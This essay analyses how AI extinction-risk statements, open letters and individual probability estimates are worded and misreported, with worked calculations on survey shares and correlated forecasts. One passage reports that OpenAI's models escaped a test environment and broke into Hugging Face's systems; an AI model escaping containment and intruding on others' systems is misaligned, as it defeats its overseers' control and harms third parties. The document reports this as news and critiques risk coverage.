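The pause letter had few signatures from the leading AI laboratories, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. They agreed that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

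To sign this statement honestly, a person has to think that the risk is above zero and that somebody can reduce it. The statement contains no probability, date or policy. Some signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei, have given percentages elsewhere, but signing did not require accepting those figures. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50 per cent could sign, and so could someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000 and reasons that a thousandth of eight billion people is eight million expected deaths, enough to make the danger a priority.

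A small survey shows how far agreement with the sentence can differ from a high p(doom). Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put the sentence to people attending a talk by Soares at Harvard University. They also asked, as a separate question, how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the 89 people who completed both the earlier and later surveys agreed with the sentence, but only 57 per cent put the probability at 40 per cent or more. At least 36 per cent of them must therefore have agreed with the priority while giving a lower probability:

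93 + 43 − 100 = 36

These people had chosen to hear a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their percentages don't represent expert opinion. The probability question also included an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their answers. Even so, many of them endorsed the sentence but didn't think catastrophe was likely.

In the preamble, the center stated a modest aim, which was to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show that a "growing number of experts and public figures" take some of them seriously. The environmentalist Bill McKibben gave a reason for signing that involved no forecast. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reported that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped that people would deal with this problem in time.

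The Center for AI Safety was the first to exaggerate its own statement. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) has the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which can be read as saying that the two risks are about the same size. The signatories had agreed only to a statement that lists AI as a priority "alongside" nuclear war.

News headlines mostly kept the word "risk" but left out the call to make reducing it a priority. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* turned a recommendation to governments into a claim about AI. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) made a similar change in its headline but printed the full statement and some of the preamble underneath. Neither headline said that the signatories expected extinction. A supporter's blog post, *AI #14*, restated the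 message as "AI poses an extinction risk" and said that "what one could reasonably call 'everyone'" had signed. The center's own announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, had noted that no Meta executives signed.

In a review of academic papers on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report that Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the center's words about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. They argue that well-known scientists among the supporters give the idea legitimacy and media attention, although researchers still dispute whether AI could escape human control.

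By 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* was describing the center's statement as "acknowledging AI extinction risks". The word "acknowledging" implies that the existence of the risks is settled. In September 2026, AFP's *Doomsday tech* made a broader claim of agreement, that "AI experts have long described the threat as critical". Its evidence was the 2023 statement, which it fairly summarised as a call to treat the issue as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. This supports a claim about the "hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures" AFP cited, but not about "AI experts" in general. The article also quoted Hussein Abbass, a computing professor who considers the situation controllable and percentage forecasts "absolutely unscientific".

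### "Pacing the Frontier" and the slowdown headlines

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the United States government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

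The signatories called for tools that could slow automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, stressed that its purpose was to prepare for later coordination. Several news organisations reported this correctly. SiliconANGLE's headline, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), is accurate and no longer than most. The German news agency DPA used a looser headline, *Over 1,000 AI workers urge safeguards to slow AI development* (2026), but explained in its first sentence that the safeguards would allow people to slow AI "if necessary". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote "if it ever becomes necessary" and added that the signatories weren't asking any company to slow down at the moment.

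Other reports left the condition out of their headlines. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) also opened by saying that staff had "urged the US government to slow the pace of artificial intelligence development", though its second sentence quoted the request for tools. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* included the condition in its opening sentence, which mentions tools for slowing development "if necessary".

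In September, when a researcher's resignation from Anthropic caused new alarm, journalists cited the letter as background but no longer quoted it. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* said that employees had urged the government "to coordinate a global slowdown". AFP wrote that more than 1,000 employees had called on Washington to support "a coordinated slowdown". Neither article gave readers anything to check the claim against, whereas in July readers of CNN or Notebookcheck could correct the headline from the story below it.

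The word "slowdown" has some justification. "Pace" is a soft term, but companies already under pressure to go faster have little need for an international agreement to speed them up, so the term probably implies slowing down. Anthropic, which endorsed the letter, told CNN that the tools should include "the ability to slow" AI development. Some signatories also want a slowdown soon. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of names and all 70 public comments on the day of publication. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", and David Clyde, also of OpenAI, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

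Others signed while opposing a slowdown now, or doubting that one would help. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI said the United States should avoid slowing down while its competitors advance. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one. Dawn Song of Meta wrote that "we may never need it". A headline about "employees" calling for a slowdown attributes Gao's opinion to Moore and Sawyer as well.

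Only 70 of the 1,134 people then on the list wrote comments, so the comments don't show which opinion is more common. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". His impression fits the text, though Gao and Clyde show that it doesn't fit everyone.

The signatories asked for the means to slow AI development and left open whether to use them, so "calling for a slowdown" fairly describes some of them but not the text they jointly signed. Dropping "if necessary" also makes them sound more certain about the danger than the text does, since someone can want the ability to slow development without believing that it is already moving too fast.

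Supporters described the signatures as a consensus. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan of "such strong consensus on this point". The qualifier "on this point" matters because The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* used the same comments to show how much the signatories disagreed about everything else. Anthropic went further than Johnston, welcoming "broad agreement across the field".

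### What a list of names can show

Whether the agreement was broad depends on how many people could have signed. For "Pacing the Frontier" a rough comparison is possible, because only employees of certain companies were eligible. On the evening of publication Andrew Trask counted the names on the letter's website and took staff numbers from LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz reprinted the result:

| Company | Staff | Signatories | Share (per cent) |
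|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8 |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3 |
| Google / DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9 |
| Together | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2 |

The figures are approximate. The staff number in the third row seems to cover only Google DeepMind, but the Google signatories include people in other divisions, such as Google Cloud, so DeepMind's true share is probably below 1.9 per cent. The list was also still growing, and it had 1,324 names by 2 August, when Willison (2026) mentioned the letter on his blog.

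If everyone who signed meant it, Trask's figures show that at least 4 per cent of these employees agree with the letter, but they give no useful upper limit. Concluding that only 4 per cent agree would repeat Sundin's mistake with the survey's "4 per cent response rate", because nobody knows how many of the other 25,164 employees had seen the text by that evening. Some of those who had may have disagreed with it, and others may have agreed but preferred not to sign. Publicity clearly mattered to some people, since 267 of the 1,134 signatories on akrolsmir's list, nearly a quarter, are anonymous.

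This uncertainty matters less for claims that don't depend on what share of researchers agree. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so fear of losing control of AI is plainly not confined to the fringe, though someone could have dismissed it as an outsiders' worry before 2023. Knowing who signed is enough to support that conclusion even if most of their colleagues disagree, but a sentence beginning "AI researchers believe" would then be wrong.

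Mowshowitz noticed that the organisers seemed to have concentrated on senior staff, and that far more than 4 per cent of "the biggest names" had signed. This makes the list stronger evidence that influential people are concerned. But the signatories are also less typical of employees in general, so their prominence does not help a reporter describe the workforce as a whole.

A survey can measure agreement with the same statement because it also records the people who don't agree. Kestin and Soares cite two surveys that used the Center for AI Safety's sentence. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 per cent did. The two groups answered at different times and neither consists of AI experts, so the results can't show what percentage of experts agreed with the statement in 2023. They show that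 support for the sentence can range from a minority to a large majority, depending on who is asked. Collecting signatures from the same two groups would have identified only the supporters, without showing that most of the students did not agree.

### The case for a short text

Organisers know that their signatories disagree, so they keep the text short. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because "it dilutes the message". The newspaper reported that he also thought a brief statement could unite experts who differ about the risks or the remedies, and Columbia Journalism Review gave the same reason for the statement's length of 22 words. Hendrycks told Fortune that with a longer text "people might object to small details".

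A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that 90 per cent of experts would accept any one of his 30 interventions, and that each person's opinion of one tells us nothing about their opinion of the others. The share who would accept all 30 is:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04, or 4 per cent

People's opinions tend to be correlated, so the true share would be higher, and some people sign texts they only mostly agree with. Still, each added clause gives someone a reason to refuse. The pause letter, for example, included seven extra policies, and some signatories hedged their support within days.

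Short joint statements can also create common knowledge in a way that surveys can't. People have common knowledge of a fact when all of them know it and each knows that the others do. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said that he signed "Pacing the Frontier" to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. An anonymous survey may reveal that many employees worry about the speed of AI development, but an employee at Google can't learn from it which counterparts at OpenAI are prepared to say so openly. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote in his comment that coordination becomes possible once everyone at the various laboratories, in China as well as the United States, sees that all the others also think they need to slow down. The list falls well short of this much stricter condition, since some of its signatories don't want a slowdown.

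Critics reply that a statement vague enough for everyone to sign may not commit the signatories to anything. Fortune suspected that the 2023 statement's lack of detail appealed to Altman and Amodei because it made their technology sound powerful without restricting what they could do. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the Harvard survey, went through "Pacing the Frontier" clause by clause in comments that Mowshowitz reprinted. He welcomed it as progress but called "pace" a weasel word. He also suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of tests, while signatories could privately mean the end of humanity.

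Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and defends it. He thinks many people would not have signed if the letter had said "stop", and that it says about as much as it could without losing signatories. If he is right, a reporter who writes that the employees want a slowdown is assigning them a position that the letter left open so that people who disagreed about it could sign.

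## Personal estimates by famous people: Hinton, Amodei and Clifford

Many accounts of what "experts" think about AI risk rely on a few interview remarks, including those of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and the British government adviser Matt Clifford. Unlike someone who signs a letter, a person being interviewed can qualify an opinion in their own words. But the interviewer words the question, and a short answer can seem to commit the speaker to an outcome or date that only the question mentioned. Reporters may add other details later.

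### Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent

Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on machine learning. That December, an interviewer on BBC Radio 4's Today programme asked him whether his views on a possible AI apocalypse had changed. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he replied, "Not really, 10% to 20%." When the interviewer asked whether the odds had gone up, he began his answer with "If anything."

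The number was therefore Hinton's own, but it is unclear who supplied the time frame. NDTV reported a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction "over the next three decades", but those are the reporter's words, and neither quoted answer mentions a period. Hinton may have given one elsewhere in the interview, or the presenter or a journalist may have added it. Thirty years looks like an odd limit for him to choose, because he later said, in September 2026, that he used to think of the danger as 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20. A thirty-year limit would stop just as the first range begins and run ten years past the end of the second.

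Other reports attributed the thirty-year timeframe to Hinton. The headline of Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the "godfather" of AI* continues with "It could destroy humanity in the next 30 years", in quotation marks. Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, wrote that Hinton "has said" there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction within three decades. They were otherwise careful, adding that there is no consensus on whether or how this might happen, and three of their five experts answered no to the title's question.

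Macao News' *AI's 'godfather' thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more* (2024) reported from the same interview that Hinton had "upped" an earlier prediction of 10 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with his "Not really", though a reporter could fairly take "If anything" as a reluctant yes. Hinton had given the same range six months earlier, so the figure had not risen recently.

In June 2024, in a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, Hinton said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50 per cent. He explained that he did not usually give that estimate because other people thought the risk was lower. Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he considered 10 to 20 per cent plausible.

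His usual figure is therefore a blend of his own opinion and other people's. He didn't say how he combined them, but a simple weighted average gives an idea of how far he moved. Suppose his own estimate was 50 per cent, his colleagues' average was 10 and he settled on 15, the middle of his range. If *w* is the weight he gave his own opinion, then:

50*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 15, so *w* = 0.125

He would have given his own opinion one-eighth of the weight and his colleagues' opinions the rest. If his private estimate were above 50 per cent, that weight would be even smaller.

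Quoting either number without the other is misleading. *Sources for "You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are"*, a list of quotations and links, includes the remark about "more than 50%" but not the adjustment that followed. Readers will take it as Hinton's settled estimate, although he explained why he doesn't use it. Quoting only the 10 to 20 per cent hides how worried he is when he relies on his own judgement. Hinton made this confusion likely by giving two estimates and usually repeating only one, but his explanation in June 2024 was clear.

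### "Not an unreasonable estimate"

Hinton spoke to the BBC again on 9 September 2026, on the television programme Newsnight. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had just put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10 per cent. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked Hinton whether he believed this too, so the percentage, the outcome and the decade were all in her question.

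NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* has the fullest account of his answer. He said that people had never created beings that might soon be smarter than themselves, and that it would be "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1 per cent. He called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one.

With the double negative, Hinton accepted 10 per cent as a number that a sensible person might give, which is weaker than giving it himself. He would presumably say the same of 20 per cent, the top of his usual range. He can consistently call 1 per cent foolish while saying that nobody can make a sensible estimate, because someone who knows very little about a danger has no grounds for being 99 per cent sure that it won't happen. Such a person also has no grounds for being nearly certain of disaster, a point missing from the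 quoted answers.

Derbyshire then repeated Hinton's answer as "10% doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate that AI could kill all humans", and Hinton replied, "Yes." Her version left out the decade and his doubt that anyone can estimate the risk. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reproduces the programme's post on X, which quotes this second exchange and her response, "Wow… oh my God". Hinton could have repeated his qualification, but his one-word answer gave the programme a clip of a Nobel laureate agreeing without it.

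Written reports made his answer sound firmer. NDTV opened by reporting that Hinton called a prediction of "more than a 10% chance" not unreasonable, but he had said 10 per cent, and "more than" sets no upper limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 ran the headline *"AI教父"辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), part of which translates as "a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity is not scaremongering". The site quoted Hinton's doubts in full but attributed Hubinger's estimate to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned.

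凤凰网 also reports what he said about timing. After describing how his earlier ranges had shortened, he said that the danger might now be ten years away or even less. This concerns when a catastrophe could happen, and he did not say that there was a 10 per cent chance of one by then. If he did accept the decade in Derbyshire's question, his estimate had risen sharply, although 10 per cent looks lower than 10 to 20. Assuming that the risk is the same every year, a 10 to 20 per cent chance over thirty years means the following chance over ten:

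1 − 0.9^(1/3) ≈ 3.5 per cent, and 1 − 0.8^(1/3) ≈ 7.2 per cent

On that reading, his estimate for a decade had risen from between 3.5 and 7.2 per cent to 10 per cent. If his numbers were never tied to a date, nothing may have changed. The reports don't show which reading is right, so they can't support a headline about Hinton becoming more or less worried, except about how soon the danger might arrive.

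Later that month, NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reported Hinton's old range of 10 to 20 per cent for a different outcome, "catastrophic harm", which could include a disaster that most people survive. It said he described the figure as more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate. The article contrasted this with Huang's claim that there is no chance of AI destroying the world by 2030. The two men clearly disagree, but their numbers can't be compared directly because only Huang's has a date and the outcomes may differ.

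In Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), Huang objects that a prediction isn't scientific "just because it comes from a scientist". He is right about Hinton's 10 per cent estimate, and Hinton has said much the same. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Hinton telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The objection applies equally to an estimate of zero. Geo News explains in one sentence that the 10 per cent is Hinton's assessment of an uncertain risk and that no scientific testing established it.

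### Amodei's 25 per cent

In his best-known estimate, Amodei gave a clear number for an outcome he did not define. At a conference in Washington in September 2025, Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of the news site Axios, asked him for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei replied, "I really hate that term", then gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 per cent chance that they go "really, really well".

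Axios explained p(doom) as the probability that things go wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". That is one common meaning, but Amodei did not adopt it in the words Axios quoted, and his two percentages suggest that he meant something looser. They add up to 100, which leaves no room for AI to turn out fairly well or to cause serious harm short of catastrophe. Either "really, really badly" covers much more than extinction, or he was giving a rough split between good and bad outcomes and did not mean the numbers to cover every possibility.

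Journalists had to decide for themselves what Amodei meant by "really, really badly". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* (2025) explained the phrase as scenarios that threaten "societal systems", along with existential risks, misused AI and runaway outcomes. Windows Central (2025) wrote of a 25 per cent chance of "AI dooming us all", but the article's web address links the figure to job losses. Amodei had previously told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, which may be how the two warnings became confused.

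A year later, Axios used the figure again in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. It reported Hubinger's view that the odds of human extinction within ten years are over 10 per cent, and wrote that influential figures had "echoed" his position for years. Its examples were Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent, Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20 per cent and Amodei's 25 per cent. Axios quoted Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" correctly, but readers who see it in a list of extinction estimates will assume that it means extinction. The word "echoed" also implies that Amodei gave a probability for the same event over the same ten years.

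International Business Times replaced Amodei's phrase with its own, reporting a "10–25% range for civilizational catastrophe". This may be close to what he meant, but it sounds like a technical term with an established definition. Amodei is partly to blame, because he objected to the term p(doom) and then gave a percentage without saying which outcome he meant. A clause such as "by which I mean that most people die" or "including a lasting dictatorship" would have let later writers judge whether his figure belonged in their lists.

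### Clifford's two years

In Clifford's case, the problem was the time frame. In June 2023, while advising the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on AI, he told TalkTV about both near-term and long-term dangers. Verdict, a business and technology site, quotes his remarks at length. He said that, with the models he expected in two years, biological weapons and cyberattacks "could kill many humans – not all humans". He also discussed the idea that AI might surpass human intelligence within two years, which he placed at the "bullish end of the spectrum", meaning among the fastest forecasts.

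Clifford treated extinction as separate from the near-term danger of AI. He said that the existential risk in the previous month's open letter concerned what happens once people create "a new species" more intelligent than themselves. The near-term danger, he said, was that people might use AI as a weapon. The IET, a British engineering institution, quotes him as saying that AI could already help create "new recipes for bio weapons".

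Some headlines kept this distinction. The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) presented weapons as the danger and AI as something that could help produce them. McShane's (2023) article for the radio station LBC, *AI could become powerful enough to create weapons and 'kill many humans'*, also put weapons in the headline, but the photo caption says that AI systems themselves could "kill many humans" within two years. Both articles contain an almost identical sentence about AI being "behind advances" that kill many people, so they probably used the same agency report.

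Other writers changed the claim more. Mugglehead's *AI may outsmart people within two years, predicts U.K. government advisor* turned the forecast that Clifford had placed at the bullish end into his own prediction. Verdict wrote that society "may have just two years to save the world", although it quoted "not all humans" later in the article. In Euro Weekly News, Hindhaugh (2023) named Clifford, but the article also includes the line "AI could wipe out humans warn experts", which replaces one adviser with "experts" and omits his statement that not everyone would die.

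In *AI will soon be powerful enough to "kill many humans", adviser warns* (2023), the Christian charity CARE followed Clifford's remark with the news that 350 AI experts had signed a letter warning of extinction. The letter gave no date, and Clifford's two-year estimate did not refer to extinction. But a reader could easily conclude from the two together that hundreds of experts expected a disaster by 2025.

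Clifford responded on Twitter, and two specialist publications covered his response. The IET reported it as a correction, writing that, according to Clifford, the headlines about AI killing many humans within two years did not reflect his views. Verdict quoted the part in which he called the risks real but said that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance", and said he had "reaffirmed" what he said in the interview. LBC's caption and CARE's headline still have their original wording, and it is impossible to tell how many readers of the first stories later learned of his objection.

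Clifford's objection was fair when applied to the headlines about AI wiping people out, but less fair when applied to those about weapons. He had put "kill many humans" and "two years' time" in the same sentence, and a reporter who joined them was following his words. The shorter versions left out that the two years referred to when capable models might exist, and that someone would still have to use one to carry out an attack. The part of his response that Verdict quoted didn't explain this, so an editor who wanted to fix a headline had no replacement sentence.

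### Numbers in a list

Campaigners and journalists often collect personal estimates in lists, which are easy to read because each person has a single number. A selection of well-known figures looks less uniform once the outcome and time frame are added:

| Speaker | Figure (per cent) | Outcome | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20 | Extinction, in reporters' words | Thirty years, in reporters' words |
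| Hinton, September 2026 | 10, "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | A decade, in the presenter's question |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25 | Things go "really, really badly" | No date |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | About 20 | It "turns out catastrophic" | No date |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | About 50 | Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future | Within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Emad Mostaque, 2024 | 50 | AI wipes everyone out | "An undefined time period" |

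The figure reported for Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, depends heavily on which outcome is chosen. In the same year he put the chance of human extinction from building powerful AI at about 20 per cent. A list with one number per person can accurately show him at 20 or 50 per cent. At 20 per cent he appears to agree with Bengio, and at 50 per cent with Mostaque, a co-founder of Stability AI.

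The estimates also assume different conditions. Christiano's ten years begin when someone builds powerful AI, which may be far off. Bengio reached his 20 per cent partly by giving even odds to AI matching human abilities within a decade. His figure therefore allows for the possibility that AI won't reach that level by then, unlike an estimate that assumes powerful AI will exist.

The same thing can happen with lists of quotations instead of numbers. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) combines Hinton's Newsnight remark with Christiano's warning that "most people could die". Hinton had accepted somebody else's number as reasonable. The fuller quotation in Axios shows that Christiano was describing what could happen if people built superintelligence without better safeguards and then lost control of it, and even then some people might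 survive. The word "reaffirm" in the headline makes both remarks sound like endorsements of Hubinger's forecast.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists estimates that include Mostaque's 50 per cent, 70 per cent from the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and more than 80 per cent from Dan Hendrycks, then notes that all the researchers signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The statement gives no probability, so the signatures add no support to the high estimates. Hendrycks also mentions that his own figure had been about 20 per cent two years earlier, which would have placed him with Hinton.

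An International Business Times article defended combining such estimates. It called Hinton's 10 per cent, Amodei's range and the near-certainty of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky "different numbers on the same claim", namely that "the default trajectory is not safe". This is partly right, because someone who finds a 10 per cent risk of disaster intolerable and someone who expects disaster can both hold that view. But the shared claim is much weaker than most of the individual ones, and it isn't enough to determine what a government should do. The same article reports that Yudkowsky wants a complete stop to training superhuman systems, while Bengio wants limits on deploying models that could escape control.

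### Estimates that depend on one another

Even if everyone on a list had answered the same question, their numbers would be weaker evidence than they look if they had influenced one another. Hinton's adjustment shows how this happens. An invented example with five researchers shows what it does to a list. Each begins with a private estimate, hears the others' and then publishes a figure halfway between their own and the group's average of 21.2 per cent:

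| Researcher | Private estimate (per cent) | Published estimate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 11.1 |
| B | 5 | 13.1 |
| C | 10 | 15.6 |
| D | 30 | 25.6 |
| E | 60 | 40.6 |

A journalist could now write that all five experts put the risk above 10 per cent, though only two did before they compared estimates. The average is still 21.2 per cent, but the gap between the highest and lowest answers has halved. The experts learned nothing new about AI, so their agreement that the risk exceeds 10 per cent comes entirely from adjusting their estimates.

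Adjusting can still be sensible, because people have reason to be less sure of their opinion when well-informed colleagues disagree, and an average of several guesses is often more accurate than a typical single guess. A and E's published figures may therefore be better forecasts than their private ones. But it is a mistake to count the five published figures as five separate opinions.

Statisticians can calculate how much information such a group loses. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is as precise as the average of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. For ten people and a correlation of 0.5, this gives:

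10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

Ten people's estimates would then carry less information than two independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for estimates of AI catastrophe, so the size of the loss is unknown. It is unlikely to be zero, because these people read the same papers, know one another and hear one another's figures in public. On Newsnight, Hinton was responding to an estimate that the presenter had just put to him. He had used similar numbers for years, so he probably didn't take the 10 per cent from her question, but his answer still can't be counted as independent of Hubinger's estimate.

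To count independent opinions, a reporter would need to know each person's estimate before they heard from the others. For most people on these lists, that estimate isn't public. Hinton has said his is more than 50 per cent, which is well outside the range journalists usually quote.

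## One researcher's "over 10 per cent" in September 2026

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), posted the "over 10 per cent" figure on X in reply to a colleague who had just resigned, and he labelled it as his own opinion. About a day later, Hinton called it "not an unreasonable estimate" on Newsnight. Some journalists attributed the figure to Anthropic's researchers in general or moved its deadline about six years earlier, and one news site described Hubinger as a former employee.

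### What the employees wrote

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and gave the end of the decade as the date. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* printed the passage in full.

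Coxon was claiming agreement among the people building AI. He knew many of them, but he didn't say how many held this belief. He also wrote, in a passage that TechSpot (2026) quoted, that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". A person can accept that a danger exists without taking it to heart, so the two remarks don't flatly contradict each other. But the second makes it hard to read "the people building AI" as meaning nearly all of them.

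Hubinger replied within hours. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His next sentence was "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The six-question check shows how much the two sentences differ:

| Question | Coxon | Hubinger's "we" sentence | Hubinger's "I" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who said it? | A researcher who had just left Anthropic | Anthropic's head of alignment science | Anthropic's head of alignment science |
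| How many of whom? | "The people building AI" | "We" | One person |
| How likely? | "Could" | "Could" | More than 10 per cent |
| What outcome? | AI kills everyone | AI kills all humans | AI kills all humans |
| By when? | The end of the decade | No date | Within ten years |
| On what condition? | None stated | None stated | None stated |

The 10 per cent estimate is Hubinger's alone. Someone could agree with the "we" sentence and still think the chance is very small, because the sentence says "could". Hubinger also didn't say who "we" were. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) took him to mean himself and others at the company, which is the natural reading, and reported that they "do worry about this scenario".

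Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes a follow-up post in which Hubinger wrote that "the risk from present models is low". He was worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. He didn't say that his figure assumed this would happen, so the 10 per cent presumably already allows for the possibility that superintelligence doesn't arrive within the decade. If so, his estimate of the risk if superintelligence is built by then would be higher.

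A third Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, made the broadest claim, writing that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", that this could happen "in the next few years", and that senior employees were generally more concerned. He noted at the top of the post that he was writing in a personal capacity, which indicates that Anthropic did not approve it, but his claim is still about a whole industry.

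Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, doubted that the industry was so united. NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* quotes his impression that views like Coxon's are held by "at least a large minority" at Anthropic, but are less common at OpenAI and "not that common" at laboratories such as DeepMind and Meta. Rao gave no data either. If he is right, Hubinger's "we" is fair for a large part of Anthropic, but Marks's "AI developers" includes many people who disagree.

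### From one person to "researchers"

Fox Business left "personally" out of its headline and opening sentence, though it printed Hubinger's post in full further down. The British radio station Gaydio, which carried a Sky News report, began with "There is a more than 10% chance" and named the source only at the end of the sentence. A listener who missed the attribution would have taken the figure for an established probability.

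The Los Angeles Times made the larger change in the summary above its article. The summary attributes to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" an estimate of more than 10 per cent for the chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". This contradicts the article itself, which attributes the figure to Hubinger alone and gives the right period. The Nightly's headline, *Anthropic researchers warn AI could ‘kill all humans’ within a decade*, also uses the plural, but with better reason. Several employees did give such a warning, though only Hubinger gave the ten-year period.

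Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported in its first sentence that "AI researchers" had "publicly acknowledged" a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. Most researchers might well accept that much weaker version of Hubinger's statement, but three employees of one company had not spoken for the rest of the field. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, attributed the warning to the company itself and called it a threat. In the United States Senate, Bernie Sanders announced legislation to pause AI development and spoke of an admission by "the very people building this technology" (Fortune, 2026).

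The date probably changed because "within the next decade" and "this decade" sound alike. In September 2026 the first runs to 2036 and the second to about 2030. The Irish Times put the deadline at 2030 and joked that there was little point in paying into a pension. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10 per cent chance over ten years would give the following chance for the 4.3 years to the end of 2030:

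1 − 0.9^0.43 ≈ 4.4 per cent

The shorter deadline therefore more than doubles the risk implied by the same percentage. Hubinger might not accept 4.4 per cent either. He thinks that present models pose little risk and that self-improvement is happening faster than Anthropic expected, but he didn't say which years he thinks are most dangerous, so a reporter who wanted a figure for 2030 would have had to ask him for one.

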